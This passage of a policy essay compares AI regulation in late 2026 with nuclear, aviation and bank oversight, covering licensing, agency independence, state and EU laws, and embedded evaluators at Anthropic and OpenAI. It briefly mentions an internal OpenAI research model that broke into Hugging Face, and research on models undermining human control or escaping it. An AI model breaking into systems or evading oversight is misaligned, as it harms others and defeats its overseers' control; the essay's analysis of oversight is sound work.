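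An unofficial license may be the worst of the available options, because a company that doesn't know the standard can't prepare to meet it and can't easily show a court that the government treated a rival better. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported in August that the White House had completed its detailed framework but wouldn't describe it, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found that it was still secret in mid-October. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) did report that the framework would exempt lower-cost open models. Conner gives a partisan example, in which officials name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to new models and leave out the Democratic National Committee without anyone knowing.

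A public license would fix the secrecy but might run into the First Amendment. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that restricting the release of an open model would be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before anyone has spoken, which American courts rarely allow. They also think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, so the government might still win. In 1965 the Supreme Court ruled that film censors must decide quickly, face prompt review by a judge and carry the burden of proof. If courts treated AI models like films, regulators would have to prove that a model should be blocked. An AI license would then lose what makes an aircraft certificate so effective, which is that the manufacturer has to prove the aircraft is safe.

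One compromise would be to copy merger law, which requires companies planning a large merger to notify the government and usually wait 30 days. If officials want to block the deal, they have to persuade a judge. An AI law like this would guarantee testers a month with each model and let the company release it if they found nothing, though a month may be too short to find a hidden danger. Licensing would make more sense for open models above some level of ability, since their release can't be undone.

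Congress hadn't settled the question by autumn. Semafor describes a bipartisan draft from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that relied on independent audits and disclosure. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Senate negotiators wanted to go further. Their draft would let the government block releases and would impose a legal duty of care, requiring companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm.

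### Detailed rules or broad principles

A law could require companies to protect their models from theft, or it could require two employees to approve every copy of a model's weights. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, call these principle-based and rule-based regulation and treat them as ends of a spectrum. An inspector can check the two-employee rule in an afternoon, and a company knows exactly how to comply. But the rule is useless if thieves find a way around the approval system, and the company can still say it followed the law. A principle covers the new route too, but it leads to arguments about what counts as enough protection.

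Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles and adding rules as people learn what works. Regulators and outside experts would closely monitor how companies interpret the principles, and the government would urgently build up its own expertise. The advice depends on seven assumptions, which the researchers list so that readers can reject them. They assume, for example, that the risks are poorly understood, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but have the wrong incentives, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.

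The case for principle-based regulation assumes both that regulators know too little to write good rules and that they know enough to tell a sound interpretation of a principle from a convenient one. These assumptions are in tension. Britain's Financial Services Authority promoted principle-based regulation before 2008, but its chief executive, Hector Sants, said in 2009 that the approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". The authority also criticized itself for how little it had supervised the bank Northern Rock.

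A government that can't hire the experts it needs should probably write more rules than Schuett and colleagues suggest, at least for matters that an ordinary inspector can check, such as computer security and record-keeping. Principles work better for deception tests, because a mandatory test would soon be out of date and companies could train their models to pass it.

### Who should run the agency

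Using an existing agency would be faster. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers under voluntary agreements with the major developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). But the department's main job is to promote American business, and combining promotion with regulation caused trouble in older industries. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974 and gave its regulatory role to the new NRC. The FAA had a duty to promote aviation until 1996, when Congress removed that duty after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people. The National Security Agency has a different conflict, because it breaks into foreign computers and may want to use the capabilities it would be judging.

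The 1974 split of the Atomic Energy Commission is a useful precedent because the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission started with the old agency's regulatory staff. Congress could similarly move the Commerce Department staff who test AI models into a new agency.

In *FDR's lesson for AI regulation*, Gruver (2026), a retired Goldman Sachs partner, opposes both a new regulator with primary authority and a larger role for existing ones. He wants Congress to require the AI industry to regulate itself, as stockbrokers do. He suspects that leading AI companies favor government control because it would keep out newcomers. But the SEC has to approve the stockbrokers' rules, so under his model Congress would still have to create or choose an agency to approve the AI industry's rules.

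Sunstein wants several commissioners because they would deliberate more and bring in more views. The FAA has a single administrator, who can act faster. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island thought the NRC's five commissioners had managed the agency badly and recommended replacing them with one administrator. President Carter kept the five-member structure but in 1980 gave the chairman sole authority in emergencies. An AI commission could copy this: the commissioners would vote on rules and licenses, but in an emergency the chair could stop a dangerous training run without waiting for a vote.

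### Independence from the president

For most of the last century, Congress could protect commissioners from being fired over policy. The Supreme Court ended this on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a reason the law allowed, such as neglect of duty. The Court ruled 6–3 that he could, because the commission exercises executive power and the Constitution gives that power to the president. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had been the legal basis for independent agencies.

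On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court let Federal Reserve governors keep their protection from being fired without cause. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that the majority relied on a tradition of shielding money from politics that goes back to the First Bank of the United States. An AI agency has no such history. It would also write binding rules and penalize companies, which the Court treats as executive work. Sunstein thinks Congress probably couldn't make his commission independent, though he doesn't rule it out. He suggests that a president could publicly promise not to fire members without cause, but no court would enforce the promise.

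The majority argues that officials answer to the president, who answers to voters, so a commissioner whom nobody can fire answers to no one. That is a serious concern for a body that might control a technology as important as AI. But AI companies also sell to the government and have disputes with it. The administration restricted Anthropic's models while fighting the company in court over military contracts. Even if security concerns justified the restriction, outsiders had reason to wonder whether the dispute had influenced it.

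The NRC shows what can happen to an agency that loses its protection. President Trump fired one of its commissioners in June 2025. AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* describes 2025 executive orders that put the agency's rules under White House review and shortened licensing deadlines. Representative Kathy Castor, a Democrat, said the agency had lost nearly 500 professional staff since Trump took office, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Latta-Backed Bills Would Speed Nuclear Reactor Construction*. All five commissioners told a House subcommittee that independence was critical to the industry's future, American Nuclear Society's *NRC commissioners testify before U.S. House subcommittee* reports. The commissioners now know that the president can remove them for a decision he dislikes, though none of these changes has caused an accident and faster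 licensing may be worth having.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out some options Congress still has. Congress could require a minimum number of members, or a supermajority, for any decision. If three of five commissioners belong to the president's party and a decision needs four votes, at least one commissioner from outside the party has to agree. The Senate could also refuse to confirm replacements, which would leave the agency unable to act.

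If the law required a license for each release, such a deadlock would halt every release, because the agency would not have enough members to approve one. Under a law that let companies release models unless the agency voted to block them, every model could be released. Congress would therefore need to specify in the law what happens in a deadlock, such as letting the chair issue a short emergency order that expires unless a judge extends it.

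Congress could also separate testing from enforcement. The Court left room for protecting officials from removal if they exercise no executive power, so Congress might be able to protect the heads of a laboratory that only tested models and published the results. A private standards body has a similar advantage, since the president can't fire its board.

### What binds AI companies in December 2026

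American federal law has no general requirement to test a frontier model or get approval to release it. The binding rules come from two states and the European Union.

| Measure | Main duties for frontier developers | Largest penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | None, though they may offer early access | None | In force, with the details secret as late as October |
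| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new model, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's, with a new state office to oversee them | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks, secure the models, notify the European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

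California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It mostly lets a company write its own safety framework and then makes it illegal for the company to violate that framework. This modest kind of principle-based regulation gives legal force to promises that a company could otherwise drop when a deadline approached, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. New York's legislature first voted to forbid the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated a version closer to California's. Both states also require companies to report serious incidents.

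The EU goes further by presuming that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations could pose a systemic risk, and requiring its developer to assess and reduce that risk. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how. Companies that sign it agree to examine four dangers (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation) and to send the Commission a report on each model by the time they release it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they obey the law.

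The European Commission can demand information, test a model itself and order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market, but it doesn't approve models in advance. It can fine a company with $50 billion in yearly sales up to $1.5 billion. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported, but those rules are separate from the duties on general-purpose models. On paper, the Commission is the strongest regulator of American frontier models, although it has had its full powers for only four months.

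The state laws may not last. Trahan and Obernolte's draft would override state laws on model development for three years, and the Senate draft would also override state AI laws. Pillsbury (2026) notes that the Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Companies reasonably complain about having to follow fifty different laws. But if Congress overrode the states before creating an agency with real powers, American companies would have fewer legal duties than they do today.

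### Whether the NRC stopped nuclear construction

Opponents of an AI agency often cite the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), arguing that if regulation held back nuclear power, it could do the same to AI. The NRC approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, when it approved four reactors. The owners of two in South Carolina abandoned them half-built in 2017. The other two, at Vogtle in Georgia, opened about seven years late and cost around $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate.

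The NRC can't have caused the collapse in reactor orders, which happened before it had done much, though its predecessor had already begun to tighten the rules. Electricity companies ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only four in 1975, the year the NRC opened. Growth in electricity demand, which had been about 7 percent a year, slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates made slow construction projects very expensive.

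Regulation appears to have had a larger effect on costs. In a 2016 study of seven countries, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found that American construction costs rose steeply, especially for reactors still unfinished at the time of Three Mile Island. Builders had to redesign and sometimes rebuild half-complete plants to meet new requirements. South Korea's costs fell over several decades, so nuclear power doesn't have to become more expensive. But South Korea also built the same designs repeatedly with the same companies, while American utilities ordered many different designs.

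Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that 72 percent of the increase in American reactor costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering and supervision, rather than from equipment and materials. Some of those engineers were dealing with new safety rules and others with poor planning, so the finding doesn't show how much of the increase the NRC caused. The NRC also doesn't explain the overruns at Flamanville 3 in France, which started up in 2024, 12 years late and at about four times its original budget. Regulation probably made American reactors a good deal more expensive, mainly because rules changed during construction, but there were many other causes.

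Aviation grew under strict rules, from about 300 million airline passengers in 1970 to more than four billion in 2019. This is partly because a manufacturer certifies a design once and sells hundreds or thousands of copies, so even a billion-dollar certification adds little to the price of each. AI is closer to aviation in this respect, since one review could cover a model with a hundred million users. Delay would be a bigger problem than the expense of the review, because a model can lose much of its value in a few months.

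Small aircraft did much worse. American manufacturers delivered nearly 18,000 in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. The manufacturers mostly blamed lawsuits, but a recession and the cost of certifying new designs also hurt. Fixed costs are much harder to bear for a company that sells 50 aircraft than for Boeing, which is a good reason to exempt small AI developers from most of the rules.

The NRC's critics are right that a regulator's incentives are lopsided. The public blames it for an accident but not for a plant that was never built, even if people breathe coal smoke as a result. An AI agency could similarly delay a model that would have sped up medical research, without patients ever knowing. Sunstein's requirement to weigh costs against benefits and a legal deadline for each review would both help a little. Congress is still trying to speed up the NRC, and a House subcommittee advanced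 five bills to do so in July, according to Daily Energy Insider's *House Subcommittee Advances Six Nuclear Bills to Streamline NRC Licensing* (2026). An AI law could set deadlines from the start and exempt training runs already under way from new rules, unless those rules address a serious danger.

### Rules between countries

A national regulator can't inspect a foreign developer. The older industries faced the same problem and had to find ways to influence reluctant countries. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member countries, audits how well each government supervises its airlines. ICAO can't punish anyone, but countries that receive foreign airlines can restrict their flights. After an audit found serious problems in Thailand in 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the FAA barred new routes to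 the United States. Thailand rebuilt its aviation regulator, and ICAO lifted its warning in 2017.

The Basel Committee's bank standards have no legal force either until countries write them into their own laws. The first standard, from 1988, grew out of a deal between the United States and Britain. Other countries had a strong reason to join, because their banks wanted to do business in New York and London. The committee publishes grades for how faithfully its members follow the rules, but bad grades have little effect on members too important to exclude. In 2014 it rated the EU "materially non-compliant", and the EU kept many of its departures from the standards anyway.

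Nuclear safeguards are stricter. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material. IAEA inspectors measure it, seal containers, install cameras and check that none has gone missing. If a country cheats, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council. Iraq hid a weapons program from the inspectors until its defeat in 1991. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

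The usual criticism of an "IAEA for AI" is that models are easy to copy and contain nothing like uranium to count. A second problem is that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only countries without nuclear weapons to accept the IAEA's inspections. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France open only the facilities they choose. An AI agency on the same pattern would inspect the countries that are behind in AI and largely exempt the United States and China, which build the most capable models.

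Altman's version, a forum that gives access to AI to countries that follow its standards, resembles the IAEA's founding bargain, in which countries that promised peaceful use received help with nuclear technology. But India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The bargain might work better for AI, but only if the forum never hands over the weights, because access to a model on its developer's computers is easier to cut off than access to a reactor.

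Britain hopes to start with something less ambitious. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its G20 presidency next year to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, from the Prime Minister's Office, lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, a considerable advantage over a club of allies, but it has no inspectors and its declarations are not binding.

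Thailand's experience suggests how such a compact could be enforced, at least in part. Governments could agree on what an independent check must include, publish the results for each country and refuse to buy AI from developers that skip the check. Countries with large markets would have to be willing to exclude a popular product, and few would find it easy to exclude an American or Chinese model that their own companies depend on. Business Quarter reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill, so Britain may be asking other governments to accept checks that its own law doesn't yet require.

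## Placing inspectors and auditors inside the companies

Independent inspectors can't check a company well if they see only what it chooses to send them. Nuclear and bank regulators therefore post resident examiners, outside inspectors who work permanently inside the companies they oversee. Aviation relies on the manufacturer's own employees instead. AI companies began admitting outsiders in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic compared its arrangement to bank supervision, but the outsiders have none of a bank supervisor's legal powers.

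### Resident inspectors and bank examiners

The NRC began posting resident inspectors at nuclear plants in 1978 and extended the program to every site after Three Mile Island. A plant usually has at least two. They read the control room log, sit in on the morning planning meeting, watch tests of safety equipment and review the reports workers file when something breaks. They answer to an NRC supervisor in another city, and the plant's managers have no say over their pay or promotion.

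People who spend years at a plant make friends there, so the NRC moves its inspectors on after seven years at most. They can't own shares in nuclear companies, and their managers visit to check that they are still objective. The drawback of rotation is that a new inspector needs time to learn what is normal at that plant.

The NRC grades each finding by how much the problem adds to the yearly chance of core damage. A green finding means the problem adds less than one in a million, a white one up to one in 100,000, a yellow one up to one in 10,000, and a red one more than that. The plant fixes a green problem itself and inspectors check the repair later. A white finding brings an extra inspection, and worse ones bring larger teams and possibly an order to shut down. The NRC publishes most of its findings, so a plant manager knows roughly what response to expect for each color.

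An inspector on site may still not understand what is happening there. The NRC's inspectors at Davis-Besse knew about the clogged air filters but didn't work out the cause. In November 2001 the agency's staff drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year so workers could look for cracks. The NRC then let the plant run until February, partly to spare the owner money.

Each of the largest American banks has dozens of examiners from the Federal Reserve or the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. They can see loan files, board papers, internal audits and figures on the bank's cash. When they find a problem, they write it up as a "matter requiring attention", or "immediate attention" if it is urgent. If the bank is slow to fix it, supervisors can lower its rating, which may stop it from buying other banks. They can then demand a written agreement and eventually issue orders and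 fines. Supervisors mostly decide for themselves how quickly to escalate.

Bank ratings and examiners' findings are secret, and a bank that reveals its own rating breaks the law. Secrecy keeps a bad rating from starting a run on the bank, but it also prevents depositors and journalists from asking why a serious problem is still unresolved after a year.

The Comptroller's office generally changes the lead examiner at a large bank every five years, and a senior examiner who leaves can't work for that bank for a year. Changing examiners every five years may be too slow to keep them from becoming friendly with the bank. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its examiners had missed so much before the financial crisis. Staff told him that examiners deferred too much to the banks, and one said they had seen this start within three weeks on the job.

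Examiners can also be stationed in the wrong part of a company. About 110 federal examiners and other staff were working at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, but none of them were in the London investment office that used the faulty risk model.

### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

Under delegated oversight, an agency uses the regulated company's own staff to do part of the agency's checking. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees check calculations, witness tests and approve results on the FAA's behalf as part of type certification. At the time of the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA office that oversaw these employees had fewer than 50 people.

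There is a good case for having a manufacturer's employees do some of the FAA's work. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the work itself, and many of the people who best understand a Boeing wing work for Boeing. But Boeing sets the pay of its employees who do this work for the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

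### What the FAA didn't know about the 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them farther forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep maneuvers. To counter this, Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. It acted only if the aircraft was both at a steep angle to the oncoming air and pulling hard in a turn. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and dropped the hard-turn requirement. The new version could move the tail by 2.5 degrees, could do it again seconds after the pilots corrected it, and relied on a single sensor.

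FAA rules don't let a single fault cause a catastrophe, so Boeing could rely on one sensor only if it classified a malfunction as less than catastrophic. It rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and respond within about four seconds. A House committee later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. The FAA didn't know about this test, although some of the Boeing employees who acted on its behalf did.

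The FAA at first kept about two thirds of the aircraft's certification plans, but by November 2016 it had handed Boeing 79 of the 91. It also left Boeing to approve the safety assessment that covered MCAS. Some FAA staff knew about the stronger version, including those who worked on its test flights, but key certification engineers told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they hadn't. The group that decided what pilots had to learn didn't know either. Boeing's chief technical pilot had asked it to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and it agreed, believing the software worked only at high speed. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group, though a jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud the next year.

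A faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. That December, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency had already reminded pilots how to switch off the automatic tail movement, and it let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. A second plane crashed in Ethiopia three months after the analysis. By then the FAA had a good deal of the information it had lacked before the first crash.

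Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but tried to improve the information that reaches the FAA. Manufacturers have to disclose any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA has to approve each employee who acts for it and assign that person an adviser at the agency, and managers who interfere face penalties. The FAA also can't delegate checks of critical design features until it has reviewed the company's assumptions about how pilots will react.

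The law dealt mainly with design, but the next failure was in manufacturing. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. The NTSB put most of the blame on Boeing but also found that the FAA, in its audits, had failed to deal with repeated problems in Boeing's factory records. The FAA sent in more inspectors and limited 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates again.

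### What supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's assets tripled between 2019 and 2021 to more than $200 billion, as technology startups deposited money from their investors. The bank put much of this money into long-term bonds. About 94 percent of its deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit, so customers had strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

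Federal Reserve examiners saw many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses. In late 2021 they criticized its tests of whether it could survive a wave of withdrawals. In May 2022 they found serious faults in its board's oversight, its risk management and its internal audit. In August they lowered its rating and decided to draw up an agreement that would commit it to fixing the problems. They hadn't finished the agreement when the bank failed seven months later. It then had 31 unresolved findings, about three times the number at similar banks.

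Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for much of 2022. When its model showed that higher interest rates would hurt it too much, managers changed the model's assumptions, which lowered the reported risk. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and were about to withdraw another $100 billion when regulators closed the bank on March 10.

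The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, concluded that supervisors hadn't fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and hadn't done enough to make it fix the problems they did find. Staff told the reviewers that policy changes had pushed them to collect more evidence before acting. Michelle Bowman, who later took over Barr's job, thinks examiners paid too much attention to procedures and paperwork and too little to the bank's financial risks. The record partly supports both views, since supervisors were slow to act and also rated the bank's access to cash as satisfactory until the end.

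The two cases call for different remedies. The FAA would probably have made better decisions about MCAS if every official involved had known what the software could do, so a duty to disclose changes was a sensible response. More disclosure would have helped much less at Silicon Valley Bank, where examiners had recorded many of the faults a year earlier. The examiners needed deadlines, with consequences that took effect automatically unless someone senior took responsibility for stopping them.

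### METR at Anthropic

Until recently, outside testers mostly tested finished AI models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. They also can't show whether a company's monitors cover every use of the model by its own staff.

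In September 2026 Amodei promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that such evaluators could observe models during training, follow the company's decisions and talk to its staff. The company let in a team from METR in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment.

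*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that METR's access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and that Anthropic encourages employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how it designs its models. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

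The first results came out on November 5 in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's willingness to disagree publicly with the company within three weeks shows some independence.

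The companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the narrow categories described in October. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It explained that the material could speed up other AI developers, which is a real concern. METR did list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what kind of material is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what it means.

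Before the terms came out, the writer SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR couldn't be a meaningful check at all, because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR had itself disclosed the ties. The November reviews partly answer the worry about friendliness, though three weeks was also long enough for friendliness to develop at the New York Fed. They don't address Anthropic's power to revoke METR's authority, since Anthropic has no legal duty to keep METR, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

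Financial ties are a further problem with some of the other evaluators. Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Part of Accenture's business is helping other companies adopt AI, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with a leading supplier. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

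### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman made a similar promise of "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is much narrower than he promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this access isn't comparable to an employee's.

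Transluce has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behavior. It can study a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff use, and read their raw reasoning. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access, but Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment and can bring disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

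The public version can't include results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because the model that broke into Hugging Face was an internal research model. Outsiders could read a reassuring report on OpenAI's released models while the board committee was reading a worrying one about the next model.

Apollo Research has placed six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are studying whether training rewards models for undermining human control, and whether anyone would notice if a model tried. Under the publication terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't request removals simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish anything based on a conversation with an OpenAI employee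 unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

That rule would have mattered at Boeing, where some employees knew about the slow reaction in the simulator and the company did not want to confirm it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

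METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

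The terms are still better than the ones OpenAI used a year earlier, because assessors can now explain in public what they weren't able to see. The sample contract in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything and made even its own terms confidential.

| | NRC inspectors at a plant | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
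|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Nearly everything on site | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, approved employees | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
| Length | Permanent, with rotation | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, with a larger study planned for 2027 |
| Right to publish | The NRC publishes most findings | Yes, with no company veto | Yes, two reports | Yes, but nothing on internal-only models |
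| Redaction | Mainly security details and trade secrets | Anthropic can require it, and METR can comment | OpenAI can request it, and Apollo can explain the effect | OpenAI can request it, and Transluce can explain the effect |
| Who can end it | Only the government | Anthropic, since no law requires the arrangement | It lapses unless both sides extend it | It lapses unless both sides agree on the next study |
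| After a serious finding | More inspections, possibly a shutdown | The company decides | The company decides | The company decides, and a board committee sees the full report |

These arrangements mostly address the FAA's problem, a lack of information, and METR's access at Anthropic is a fairly strong remedy for it. They do almost nothing about the problem at Silicon Valley Bank. When METR concluded that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a warning threshold in July, it could publish its opinion but couldn't require any new safeguards.

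### How much an audit can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing*, from January 2026, defines four AI Assurance Levels that describe how far outsiders can trust an audit. At level 1, which the paper considers the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. At level 2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and look at risks across the whole company. Level 4 is the first at which they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It considers levels 3 and 4 not yet technically feasible.

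On this scale, METR's work at Anthropic looks close to level 2, at least for the risks it covers. Transluce's six weeks of work are harder to place, because Transluce sees some things in depth but only a small part of the company. None of the assessors could promise to detect a company determined to mislead them. A level 2 audit of Boeing might have found the simulator result, but only if an auditor had thought to ask for it.

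The same proposal would give each audit finding an expiry condition, so the finding lapses when one of its assumptions stops being true. If the FAA's view of MCAS had rested on a stated limit of 0.6 degrees, it would have lapsed in March 2016. This approach would suit AI well. For example, a finding about an AI agent could lapse when the company gives the agent access to a new network.

Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" the largest risks is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra wants the evidence to be public so that researchers can work out what the standards should be, which is hard to reconcile with the redactions in METR's report.

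Her objection is strongest for judgments about a model's intentions. Auditors can already check simpler things, such as whether monitoring was on during every training run or whether managers overruled safety staff. Several of the failures of 2026 were of this kind.

### Public examiners and private auditors

Merlin Stein and colleagues studied nine auditing regimes in other industries for *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), to decide which AI audits public bodies should do and which private auditors could do. They argue that the case for public auditors is stronger when the product is more dangerous, the information is more sensitive, and the company's claims cost more to verify. They conclude that government staff should take a direct part in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public supervision could check a company's governance and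 security, and run tests that need only ordinary access to the model. A jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for this work.

METR and Apollo Research are doing much of the work that Stein and colleagues would assign to the government. This is understandable, since most of the experts work outside government and the agency that would do it doesn't exist. But a nonprofit can't compel a company to hand over evidence, and it may be reluctant to offend a company that controls its access.

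Clark and Hadfield (2020) propose a larger role for private bodies in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. The government would set the results that companies must achieve, license private regulators, and require each company to buy the services of one. Competition would push the regulators to invent better methods, but it could also push them to be lenient, as it did with the credit-rating agencies. Clark and Hadfield discuss those agencies and the 737 MAX as warnings. Their scheme therefore still requires the government to have its own experts who can catch a lax regulator.

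*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, from November 2026, proposes embedding federal examiners in the companies. Giving them a legal right of entry would fix the weakest part of the present arrangements, because a company couldn't end their access or limit them to a list of approved employees. They could also see the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report, under the kind of secrecy that protects a bank's records. Private evaluators could stay and publish what they are free to.

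A right of entry wouldn't be enough by itself, since the Federal Reserve had one at Silicon Valley Bank and the bank still failed. The law would also need to specify what happens after an examiner finds a problem. Suppose an examiner discovers that a company isn't monitoring a fifth of the AI agents its staff use. The company might get 14 days to fix this. If it didn't, it couldn't start a larger training run, and after 45 days it would have to switch off the unmonitored agents. A senior official could extend either deadline, but only by signing a written reason and sending it to Congress. The deadlines here are invented and could well be wrong, but because they would apply automatically, enforcement wouldn't depend on an official having the courage to start it.

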